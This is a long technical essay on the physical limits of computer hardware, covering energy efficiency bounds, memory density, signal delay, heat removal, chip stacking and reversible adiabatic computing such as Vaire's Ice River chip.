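At 16 bits, the remaining gain has fallen only from 207-fold for the H100 to about 170-fold for Rubin. AMD's MI455X would be closer to the floor, at about 120-fold, if it draws 2,000 watts. At the pace of Koomey's law since 2000, a 170-fold improvement would take 20 years.

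Mixing precisions could put the gap anywhere from 19-fold (Rubin at 4 bits against the 16-bit limit) to 2,700-fold (Rubin at 16 bits against the 4-bit limit). With matched precisions, the gap is widest at 4 bits, partly because a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one under the square rule, whereas on Rubin it needs about a ninth.

The 4-bit gain would have to come mostly from reducing the energy each switch uses. Rubin uses 66 femtojoules per operation, enough for about 1,000 switches if each takes about 64 attojoules, including its wire. At the estimated limit, an operation with 300 switches, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, would have 0.7 attojoules for each. On this rough breakdown, leaner circuits would contribute a factor of three or four, and smaller, lower-voltage transistors and wires would have to contribute about 90.

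### Forethought's much higher ceiling

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, roughly estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that irreversible computing could reach at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J for 8-bit numbers, about 25,000 times the CMOS limit at the same precision. This estimate is for technologies beyond today's. For present technology, Forethought uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold gain.

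Forethought's calculation starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's efficiency, which Forethought takes to be about 10¹³ FLOP/J.

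An ordinary multiplier erases far more than ten bits, because each gate inside it loses information. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) calculates that an AND gate with random inputs loses 0.82 k of entropy, or about 1.2 bits. A full adder, which outputs a two-bit count of the 1s among its three input bits, loses the same amount when its inputs are random. Extending the 4-bit design to 8 bits takes 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. If each of these discards its inputs, one multiplication erases about 120 to 140 bits, and the ceiling falls to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

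A multiplier could come close to Forethought's ten bits only if it undid its intermediate steps instead of erasing them. This is reversible computing, which Forethought treats as a separate way to exceed its ceiling. The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ therefore describes a machine that is reversible within each operation but not between them.

Requiring transistors to switch reliably lowers the ceiling much further. The 8-bit design has about 1,800 transistors, of which perhaps 180 switch in each operation. At 0.4 attojoules per switch, the minimum Mamaluy and colleagues give for reliable logic, an operation takes about 73 attojoules. That corresponds to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, about 2,000 times below Forethought's ceiling, and excludes the energy used by wires and control circuits. Mamaluy and colleagues note that error-tolerant work, such as running a neural network, could use less than 0.4 attojoules per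 switch. Accepting more errors could recover part of the difference.

### The case that the limit is near

Some researchers think conventional computers are already close to their limits. In 2016, DeBenedictis and colleagues wrote that computers used only 100 to 10,000 times kT of energy per operation. They concluded that efficiency could not keep improving at its historical rate for more than a few decades.

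They count a single step of logic, such as one use of an AND gate, as an operation. A FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. The upper end of their range fits present hardware, since the best transistors use 7,000 to 12,000 kT per switch. The lower end is too low, because 100 kT is the floor for reliable switching and no commercial chip is near it. A complete gate with its wires uses more energy than a single transistor. Ho and colleagues put it at 100 attojoules or more, and 100 attojoules is about 24,000 kT.

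DeBenedictis and colleagues also show that predictable inputs can lower the minimum heat. They describe a memory element, modelled on the synapses between nerve cells, that changes only when it receives new information. If relevant data arrive 1% of the time and differ from what the element has stored in 1% of those cases, it loses an average of 0.0006 k of entropy per step. Its minimum heat is then about a thousandth of the Landauer limit for one bit. Special-purpose devices might therefore have a lower floor than logic gates, even without full reversibility.

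Jacob Cannell makes a stronger argument in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay claiming that the human brain is already close to the practical limits of computing. Because a bit with an energy of only kT ln 2 is too unreliable to use, he takes one electronvolt as the practical minimum for a fast and reliable bit. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and is almost the same as a 40 kT barrier.

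Cannell applies the same reasoning to wires. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must pass the bit on reliably. Sending a bit then takes about one electronvolt per nanometre, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which is close to the real figure. He estimates that GPUs of 2021 used the energy of a few hundred electrons per switch, about a hundred times his minimum. Since each transistor also needs perhaps ten wire segments, he concludes that GPUs were probably only about ten times above their practical limit.

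The wire argument is the weakest part. The energy in a capacitance is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.1 should cut the energy per millimetre a hundredfold, from about 200 femtojoules to 2. Cannell expects only a tenfold drop, from 100 femtojoules to 10. Thermal noise doesn't prevent the larger drop, since it is only about 0.14 millivolts on a one-millimetre wire. The voltage on long wires is high because of the transistors at their ends, so the agreement at 1 volt is little evidence of a physical minimum for wires.

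### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell confuses the energy a bit needs with the energy a machine must lose when it erases the bit. A machine can in principle recover most of a bit's energy during erasure, and Jun and colleagues' feedback trap supports this.

The reply also argues that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down at the other end could in principle recover the launch energy. Superconducting wires and light can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell's limits therefore depend on what engineers can build, and the reply calls it misleading to present them as thermodynamic.

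Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, and that these turn all of a bit's energy into heat. He considers light impractical for short connections because its wavelength is about a thousand times too large, and superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. He also doubts that reversible computers will ever work at room temperature. But he accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation", a qualification he had sometimes left out.

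With that qualification, Cannell's energy figures are close to those of Ho and colleagues. The lean 8-bit multiplier switches about 180 transistors. If each switch takes one electronvolt and its wires take ten, an operation takes about 2,000 electronvolts, which is equivalent to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. This is less than three times Ho and colleagues' limit of 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Cannell finds less room for improvement mainly because he compares a GPU with an ideal device that does "all the same logic", so his comparison excludes any savings from simpler circuits.

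The reply's own minimum for an 8-bit multiplication, 0.32 electronvolts, has the same weakness as Forethought's ceiling. It is based only on the 16 input bits and leaves out the information lost at each gate. Counting the losses at every gate gives at least 2 electronvolts, even if each erasure happens at the Landauer limit.

### The gap under each definition

The table's first five rows compare a complete 8-bit operation on a Rubin chip with different limits. The other rows cover single switches or logic steps, so their gaps don't apply to a complete operation.

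| Limit | Hardware compared with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erased bits per operation (Forethought) | Rubin, 8 bits | 4 million |
| Landauer limit, about 130 erased bits per operation | Rubin, 8 bits | 350,000 |
| Reliable switching at 0.4 attojoules, lean multiplier, no wires | Rubin, 8 bits | 1,800 |
| One electronvolt per switch and ten for its wires, lean multiplier | Rubin, 8 bits | 400 |
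| CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues) | Rubin, 8 bits | 150, with a range of about 30 to 800 |
| Landauer limit, one bit per switch | Best transistors of 2026 | 10,000 to 17,000 |
| Reliable switching at 0.4 attojoules | Best transistors of 2026 | about 100 |
| kT per logic step (DeBenedictis and colleagues) | Computers of 2016 | 100 to 10,000 |
| One electronvolt per switch, same logic (Cannell) | GPUs of 2021 | 10 to 100 |

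## How densely computers can be packed

A small computer needs room for its memory, wires short enough for signals to cross within a clock cycle, and enough surface to shed its heat. Memory chips still use hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of times more space per bit than atomic-scale storage would require. For fast logic, heat is a much tighter constraint than space.

### Atoms per bit

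Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk he gave in December 1959, argued that a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms could hold one bit. The cube would be made of one of two metals, depending on the bit's value. He allowed 125 atoms so that the bit would survive if a few atoms drifted. He estimated that all the books in the world, some 24 million volumes, contained about 10¹⁵ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, they would fit into a cube 0.13 millimetres wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust.

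Atoms in a metal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so Feynman's 125 atoms per bit take up about 2 cubic nanometres. DNA is denser, at 32 atoms per bit according to Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues in *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*. A pair of bases with its share of the backbone has about 64 atoms and can take four forms, so it stores two bits.

The densest fast memory for AI accelerators is HBM, a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor. The newest version, HBM4, measures 12.8 by 11 by 0.775 millimetres and holds up to 48 gigabytes, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That works out at 280 million cubic nanometres per bit.

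Flash memory, which stores bits as trapped charge and keeps them without power, is much denser. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip with 332 layers of cells and 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. Each cell stores four bits by holding one of 16 levels of charge. The layers in today's flash are about 40 nanometres apart, according to imec's *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology*. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, measured mostly 40 to 50 nanometres in slightly older chips. With layers 40 nanometres apart, each bit in Kioxia's chip takes up about 350,000 cubic nanometres.

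| Storage | Volume per bit, cubic nanometres | Reading speed, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.5 | 120 per copying enzyme |
| Feynman's 125 atoms | 2 | never built |
| Missing atoms on copper, if stacked in layers | 6.4 | about 1 |
| Flash, memory layers only | 350,000 | up to 38 billion per chip |
| DRAM, whole HBM4 stack | 280 million | 16 trillion per stack |

Flash uses about 175,000 times the volume of Feynman's cube, and HBM4 about 140 million times. The comparison favours flash because its figure leaves out the silicon that supports the memory layers. Including 30 micrometres of that silicon would roughly triple the flash figure. The HBM4 figure covers the whole stack, which is mostly supporting silicon because each DRAM chip has only one layer of cells.

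A cubic millimetre of HBM4 holds about 440 megabytes. The same volume of flash holds 100 to 350 gigabytes, depending on how much supporting silicon it includes. At Feynman's density, a cubic millimetre would hold about 60 million gigabytes.

### Storing bits in single atoms

Bennewitz and colleagues tested how closely single-atom bits could be packed. Their bit was the presence or absence of one silicon atom on a surface, in a cell of 20 atoms. The other 19 kept neighbouring bits from affecting each other. When the atoms arranged themselves, the site closest to an occupied one was almost always empty, so tighter packing would have favoured some patterns of data over others. They concluded that Feynman's spacing of five atoms had been about right.

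Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, stored 8,128 bits by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper. Each bit took up 1.3 square nanometres, half the area in the silicon experiment. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) reports a 24-bit array at 0.74 square nanometres per bit. Both memories are flat, but Kalff and colleagues propose stacking theirs in layers 5 nanometres apart, which gives the volume in the table.

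Stability is a serious problem. Bennewitz and colleagues estimate that one of their silicon atoms would jump out of place about once every two to three years at room temperature, so a memory with a billion of them would have about ten errors per second. The chlorine gaps stayed in place for at least 44 hours at 77 kelvin, but the energy barrier that holds them is only 0.3 electronvolts. At room temperature, the researchers' formula gives about 400 million jumps per second for each gap.

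An atom can store more than one bit. Frank (2002), in *Physical Limits of Computing*, pointed out that a nucleus's spin can hold one bit and the choice of isotope up to about eight more. He doubted that anyone would achieve stable storage denser than 10 bits per cubic ångström (a thousandth of a cubic nanometre) within a century. That density is 20,000 times what Feynman proposed, and the Bekenstein bound allows far higher densities.

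### Why the densest memories are slow

An HBM4 stack can deliver its entire contents in about 24 milliseconds. The flash chip sends up to 4.8 billion bits per second over each data line, according to Kioxia (2026). With the usual eight lines, reading the whole chip takes about a minute. Writing it at 85 megabytes per second takes about 50 minutes.

The atomic memories are many orders of magnitude slower. Both groups used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a fine tip over a surface and measures the current between the tip and the surface. Bennewitz and colleagues read about 120 bits per second, the rate at which an enzyme copies DNA into RNA. Kalff and colleagues needed about a minute to read 64 bits and two minutes to rewrite them.

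Much of this slowness comes from the equipment, but smaller bits also give weaker signals. In the silicon experiment, about 1.2 billion electrons per second flowed between the tip and the surface. Reading faster means counting fewer electrons per measurement, so random variation in the count matters more. In 160 nanoseconds, the tip would collect about 200 electrons, and the count would typically vary by 7%. That variation would be as large as all the other noise in the experiment, so Bennewitz and colleagues put the maximum reading speed at roughly 10 million bits per second.

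Many tips could work at once, and engineers had already built an array of 1,024. Even at the maximum speed, such an array would be more than a thousand times slower than one HBM4 stack. Kalff and colleagues think their memory could reach a million bits per second. At that rate, a single tip would take five years to read the 0.1-millimetre-wide cube they imagine holding the Library of Congress.

A small computer therefore has to keep the data it is working on in something like DRAM. Flash can hold much more, but it suits data that the computer reads in big blocks and seldom changes.

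### Signal delay

The H100's clock runs at 1.83 gigahertz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second. Light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle, so a circuit can send a request to another circuit and get a reply within that cycle only if the two are at most 8 centimetres apart.

Signals in a chip's wires are much slower. A signal has to charge the wire's capacitance through its resistance, and the time this takes is proportional to the product of the two. Both grow with length, so doubling a wire's length quadruples the delay. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance but leaves its capacitance per centimetre about the same, so thinner wires are slower. Designers insert repeaters, gates that restore the signal at intervals, so that the delay grows only in proportion to the distance. Markov reported in 2014 that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, and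 that a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle.

For larger machines, Markov draws on a limit Fisher published in 1988. Suppose a program takes T steps on one processor, and all of them contribute to a single answer. A parallel machine that finishes in time t can use only the processors whose signals can arrive within that time. In three dimensions, their number grows at most as t³. Each can perform steps in proportion to t, so together they perform at most about t⁴ steps. The shortest possible time therefore grows as the fourth root of T, or as the cube root in a flat machine.

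Leaving out constant factors, a program of 10¹² steps would need at least 10,000 units of time on a flat machine and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Markov describes the gain from the third dimension as "significant but not dramatic". The gain also requires a machine that grows taller as it grows wider, since a fixed number of layers improves the time by at most a constant factor. The limit matters little for work that splits into independent pieces, such as many web searches.

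In 1959 Feynman guessed that a computer able to recognise faces might have to be as large as the Pentagon, and noted that the time signals took to cross it would limit its speed. The same delay affects today's data centres. Light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall, which is about 600 cycles of the H100's clock. It crosses a one-centimetre computer in a sixteenth of a cycle, so the speed of light hardly matters in a machine that small, where the resistance of the wires matters much more.

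### Heat from a one-centimetre cube

If liquid cooling removes 100 watts per square centimetre from all six faces of a cubic computer one centimetre wide, the computer can use 600 watts. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, it could erase 2.1 × 10²³ bits per second, which is consistent with Frank's figure of 3.5 × 10²² for a 100-watt machine. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin, it could perform 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, or 1 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations. One Rubin chip is about four times as fast and uses almost four times as much power.

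The cube has room for far more circuits than it could run at full speed. If each layer were 30 micrometres thick and as dense as TSMC's "2-nanometre" process, the cube would contain 333 layers and about 8 trillion transistors. If a tenth of them switched in each cycle at 1.83 gigahertz, using 64 attojoules each, including the wires, the cube would produce about 92 kilowatts of heat. That is 150 times what the cooling could remove, so only two of the 333 layers could run at full speed.

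Better transistors would help, but not enough to fill the cube. Reaching the estimated CMOS limit would cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 90, but the full cube would still produce about 1,000 watts.

Smaller computers are easier to cool because they have more surface area per unit of volume. A cube of width L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, a ratio of 6/L, so a cube a tenth as wide can shed ten times as much heat from each cubic centimetre.

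| Width of cube | Heat removed at 100 watts per square centimetre | Heat per cubic centimetre | 4-bit operations per second at Rubin's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 60,000 watts | 60 watts | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 centimetre | 600 watts | 600 watts | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 millimetre | 6 watts | 6,000 watts | 9 × 10¹³ |

Heat also travels a shorter distance to escape a small object. At this rate of cooling, the centre of a solid silicon ball one centimetre across would be about 17 degrees hotter than its surface. In a ball ten centimetres across, the difference would be about 170 degrees, enough to ruin the circuits. Because of the same effect, Feynman expected that bearings in tiny machines could run without oil, since the heat of friction would escape quickly, but that a tiny petrol engine wouldn't work, since the fuel would lose its heat too fast to explode.

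The figures in the table apply only if something carries the heat away. A machine a millimetre wide, with no pump and only air around it, could shed far less than 6 watts.

### Stacking chips

Stacking puts circuits closer together. If engineers cut a square chip into four smaller squares and pile them up, the distance from one edge to the other falls by half, and the pile is only about a tenth of a millimetre high. Shorter wires also use less energy. But with a cooler on top, heat has to leave through a quarter of the area, and heat from the bottom layer has to pass through the three above it. The glass-like insulation between layers conducts heat about a hundredth as well as silicon.

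High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks chips to move data faster, but stacking also makes heat harder to remove. Each HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 vertical connections and exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 lines, twice as many as its predecessor. Samsung's version can transfer up to 3.3 terabytes per second, according to Design & Reuse. Doubling the number of lines increased power use and heat, so Samsung had to redesign the memory chips to use less energy. ServeTheHome reports that heat becomes the main constraint as stacks approach 20 or more chips. SK hynix, another HBM maker, is developing a part that conducts heat out of the hottest area, and it aims to reduce the stack's thermal resistance by more than 30%.

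Height is the other difficulty. An industry standard limits an HBM4 stack to 775 micrometres, so manufacturers grind the chips thinner to fit more layers. Choe gives a thickness of 56 micrometres for the chips in an eight-layer Samsung stack and 37 for those in a twelve-layer one. A sixteen-layer stack requires chips about 30 micrometres thick, according to analysts cited by TrendForce. Manufacturers also plan to join the copper contacts of neighbouring chips directly, which removes the solder bumps and filler between them and lets heat through more easily. The height limit may rise to about 900 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Samsung-Backed Vertical Die Research Reportedly Targets 10x I/O and 4x Bandwidth Gains* (2026).

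Flash stacks can be much taller because very few cells are active at once. imec projects about 1,000 layers and 100 billion bits per square millimetre by 2030, in a stack about 30 micrometres thick. That is 2.7 times as many bits per area as Kioxia's chip, but almost all of the gain would come from building higher, since each bit would take up only about 15% less volume. Moving the layers closer together is difficult because trapped charge then leaks from one cell to the next and neighbouring cells disturb each other. In imec's tests, air gaps between layers 30 nanometres apart reduced the disturbance.

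Kioxia and its partner Sandisk are bonding several finished blocks of flash cells on top of one another, aiming to exceed 1,000 layers, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026). In packages with many stacked chips, each unselected chip used to waste tens of milliamperes while another was transferring data. Kioxia reduced this to hundreds of microamperes by automatically putting the unselected chips to sleep.

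DRAM may follow flash in stacking memory cells within a single chip. Researchers at imec and Ghent University have grown 120 alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, a first step that has not yet produced a working memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Next-generation 3D DRAM approaches reality as scientists achieve 120-layer stack*. The layers tend to warp because the two crystals have slightly different atomic spacings.

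Logic has gained less from stacking. In 2014 Markov judged that the main benefits of using two or three layers were better manufacturing yields, faster connections and being able to combine different kinds of chip. Packing logic densely in three dimensions made the wiring more congested. IBM's nanostack still has only two levels of transistors.

### Which limits have moved

Markov warns against taking supposed limits at face value. He remarks that "some limits are formulated to be broken", referring to the diffraction limit, which chipmakers had got round. When a limit starts to obstruct progress, he advises finding the assumptions behind it and checking whether engineers can avoid them.

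One limit he described has proved less severe than he expected. He wrote that power constraints would soon force designers to keep 99% of a chip switched off, a condition known as dark silicon. Under the same assumptions as for the cube, running all of an H100's transistors at normal activity would take about 940 watts. The chip is rated at 700 watts, so it can apparently keep most of its circuits busy. Chipmakers have also accepted much higher power in newer chips. In the one-centimetre cube, however, more than 99% of the layers would have to stay idle.

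Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The industry once predicted in its roadmap that 45-nanometre processors would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. R&D World's *Reviewing Frontier Technologies to Determine Fundamental Limits of Computer Scaling* (2014), a summary of Markov's review, warns that some of the obstacles ahead will be "too powerful to circumvent".

Fisher's limit is among the firmest. It assumes only that a computer's parts have a minimum size and that signals have a maximum speed, so it applies to any material and any chip design. Markov thinks even quantum computers are unlikely to overcome it.

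## Computing that recovers its energy

A one-centimetre cube of stacked logic would overheat because ordinary CMOS turns a bit's stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes. A chip could instead return most of that energy to its power supply for reuse. To do this, it would have to change its voltages gradually and use gates that keep the information ordinary gates lose.

### A gate that loses no information

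IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a step of a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input. The Toffoli gate meets this condition. It takes three inputs, a, b and c, passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c only when a and b are both 1.

| First two inputs | Third output if c starts at 0 | Third output if c starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both 0 | 0 | 1 |
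| only a is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only b is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b both 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, so the output always determines the input. A second Toffoli gate would restore the inputs, because flipping c twice leaves it unchanged. The third output is a AND b if c starts at 0, and the opposite, called NAND, if c starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, so reversible gates can compute anything that ordinary gates can.

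The drawback is that every new result needs a fresh bit, and the old bits stay in memory. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer gave up on the idea because he thought these bits would soon fill a computer's memory and make it unusable.

### Bennett's method

In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear the leftovers without erasing them. Suppose a machine has to compute whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has three more bits, each set to 0.

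1. A Toffoli gate writes a AND b into the first blank bit.
2. A second Toffoli gate combines that bit with c and writes the answer into the second blank bit.
3. A simpler gate copies the answer into the third blank bit, by flipping that bit if the answer is 1.
4. The machine repeats step 2 and then step 1. Each gate undoes its earlier effect, so the first two blank bits return to 0.

The machine now holds the original inputs, the copied answer and two clean bits. No step merged two different states into one, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to any step so far. It applies only when someone erases the answer. A long program may have billions of intermediate results but only a short answer, so erasing only the answer avoids nearly all the heat the limit would otherwise require.

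The method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs a scratch bit for every bit that an ordinary computer would overwrite. In 1989 Bennett showed how to reduce the memory by using more time. The machine divides the program into short stretches. After each one, it saves a checkpoint, a full copy of its working memory, and then runs the stretch backwards to free the scratch bits. It can later clear a checkpoint by repeating the stretch that produced it.

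The table lists the resources required to run a program of about a million steps that overwrites one bit per step and needs 100 bits of working memory.

| Method | Steps | Extra memory, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | 1 million | none |
| Run backwards once, at the end | 2 million | 1 million |
| 1,024 stretches, with every checkpoint kept until the end | 4 million | 100,000 |
| 1,024 stretches, with checkpoints cleared along the way | 120 million | 2,100 |

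In the last method, the machine runs one stretch, runs the next from its checkpoint, and then repeats the first to clear the checkpoint between them. That makes three runs for every two stretches. Each pair can then be treated as a single longer stretch and paired in the same way. Ten levels of pairing take 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, runs, but the machine never holds more than 11 checkpoints at once.

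Designers can also make only part of a circuit reversible. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reversible and Adiabatic Computing* that the heat from erasure depends on how reversible the circuit is.

### Charging a wire gradually

Reversible logic alone would save almost nothing in today's chips, because the best transistors use at least 10,000 times the Landauer limit per switch. Most of the heat comes from changing voltages abruptly. Charging a capacitance C this way wastes ½CV² of energy, because at first the full supply voltage V drops across the resistance R of the transistor and wire.

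Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, over a time T, so the voltage across the resistance stays small. The current has to deliver a charge of CV in a time T, so it is CV/T. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, which over the whole ramp comes to

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

A ramp lasting 20 times RC therefore wastes a tenth as much energy as abrupt charging. The formula holds only when T is much longer than RC. If the ramp is very fast, the loss approaches ½CV².

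Abruptly charging a capacitance of 1 femtofarad to 0.7 volts through a resistance of 10,000 ohms wastes 245 attojoules. Ramping the supply voltage up over one nanosecond, 100 times the circuit's RC time constant of 10 picoseconds, wastes only about 5 attojoules.

To recover the stored energy, the supply must also lower its voltage gradually while the charge flows back. Before a transistor connects a wire to the supply, the two must be at the same voltage, or charge will rush across as in an ordinary chip. The wire's voltage depends on whether it holds a 0 or a 1, so the circuit needs a second record of the bit to control the right transistor. An ordinary chip has usually overwritten that record by then, which is why adiabatic switching needs reversible logic. According to *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper by Vaire, a London start-up that designs reversible chips,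 the circuit has to keep its inputs and outputs until it has reclaimed the energy.

*Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2021) gives the rules for such circuits. A switch must never close when there is a voltage across it, and never open while it carries a significant current. The circuit can't use diodes in its charging paths, because a diode always drops some voltage. The supply must rise and fall in ramps with flat stretches between them. Frank reports that most designs from the 1990s and early 2000s broke at least one rule. One 1994 design from MIT had a small flaw that he discovered only three years later.

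Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, simulated a shift register that followed the rules. A shift register is a chain of cells that pass bits along. In an old 180-nanometre process, each transistor lost 6.9 attojoules per cycle, between a seventh and a quarter of what today's best transistors use per switch. But the clock ran at one megahertz, about 1,800 times slower than the H100's.

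### Energy per operation and power

Doubling the duration of each ramp halves the energy lost per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so the chip's power falls to a quarter. The table starts from a hypothetical adiabatic chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 100 watts, and assumes that all its losses follow the ramp formula.

| Speed of each chip | Energy per operation | Power per chip | Chips needed for the same work | Total power |
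|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 femtojoules | 100 watts | 1 | 100 watts |
| Half | 50 femtojoules | 25 watts | 2 | 50 watts |
| One tenth | 10 femtojoules | 1 watt | 10 | 10 watts |

An ordinary chip at a fixed voltage would use 100 femtojoules per operation at every speed, so spreading the work over more chips would save no energy. Lowering the voltage as well would save some, but only over a narrow range.

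Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, says that halving the clock speed cuts "energy by a factor of four" (quoted in von Hippel, 2025, *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*). This is true of power, the energy used per second, but the energy per operation falls only by half. Two chips running at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed with half the electricity, not a quarter.

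In 2022, while at the University of Cambridge, Earley worked out in general how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed. Quanta Magazine reports that such a computer always releases some heat while it runs, but releases less as it slows down. The minimum energy per operation therefore depends on the computer's speed.

This matters most where cooling is the constraint. If the 333 layers of the one-centimetre cube used ordinary logic, cooling would allow only two to run at full speed. Suppose adiabatic layers took up the same space and gave off the same heat at full speed. Running all 333 at one-twelfth of full speed would cut the heat about 150-fold, to what the cooling can remove. The cube would then do the work of about 27 full-speed layers.

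The advantage also grows with size. If a cube of ordinary logic is made ten times as wide, it can do 100 times as much computation, because it has 100 times the surface for removing heat. An adiabatic cube made ten times as wide could do about 300 times as much as before, because it could also use some of its extra volume.

### Vaire's Ice River chip

Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. The resonator supplies the voltage ramps and takes back the charge. Frank, who now works for Vaire, says that no earlier physical chip had both reversible logic and a resonator, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip uses flat transistors in a 22-nanometre CMOS process. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that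 recycles 50% of energy* reports that its logic consists of shift registers and adders, which Earley described as deliberately simple and unoptimised because the engineers had concentrated on the resonator.

Vaire measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy it loses as heat. Ordinary logic has a factor of 1. At 500 megahertz, Ice River reached 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/factor, so the capacitors recovered 44% and the adder 29%. The adder's result matches the saving of about 30% that Science News reports.

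These results were below Vaire's expectations. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, and in May 2025 the company said initial tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn 2025, in Fortune). At the pace of Koomey's law since 2000, the energy efficiency of ordinary chips improves by a factor of 1.41 about every 16 months.

Reports differ on what the result was compared with. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the reference as a standard square-wave driver, which changes the voltage abruptly, while Science News describes it as a regular chip doing the same computation. If the driver powered the same reversible adder, the test measured how much energy the resonator saved, but not how the adder compares with a compact conventional one. The saving would disappear if the reversible adder had to switch 41% more capacitance than a conventional adder.

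Ice River nonetheless showed that a resonator and reversible logic on one chip can save energy together. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. He is not fully independent, since he and Frank published together on low-energy computing in 2016.

Earley said that Vaire's second chip would focus on the logic and aim for competitive power, speed and area. The company's online list of articles about its work, which runs to September 2026, contains no result from that chip. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's early silicon as a proof of concept. The company planned a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. Its long-term goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary silicon, according to eeNews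 Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. If all of that gain came from recovering energy, the chip could lose only 0.025% of its energy per cycle, compared with the 71% that Ice River's adder lost.

### Slower and larger chips

Running many slow chips in parallel suits AI, but it requires more hardware and doesn't help a program whose steps must run one after another.

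At recent prices, the extra hardware would cost far more than the electricity it saved. If an adiabatic chip had the price and power use of an H100 in 2023, replacing one at full speed with two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but require another $30,000 of hardware. Halving the speed saves money only if a chip's lifetime electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip.

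Frank replies that this balance can change. Ordinary logic needs a minimum amount of energy, while he sees no clear limit to how cheap each transistor can become. Energy is also worth far more in a spacecraft than on the electricity grid. By halving the speed of its adiabatic chips, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run four times as many and do twice as much work. Its owner would have to judge whether doubling the work justified four times the hardware.

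Reversible circuits also take up more space. In the designs Frank describes, a bit needs one pair of wires to signal a 0 and another pair to signal a 1, while ordinary logic can use a single wire. Vaire expects only "slightly more silicon area" and a lower top speed, and argues that cooler chips could be stacked in three dimensions. Stacking would shorten the wires, but Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, points out in Science News that engineers would still have to pay for all the silicon. He expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

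### Losses in the resonator and from leakage

Energy that returns from the logic is useful only if the power supply can store it. In the 1990s, students at MIT built reversible chips that recovered energy inside the circuit, but the external power supply then lost it, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). To avoid this loss, Vaire puts the resonator on the chip, using a design that Frank patented in 2023.

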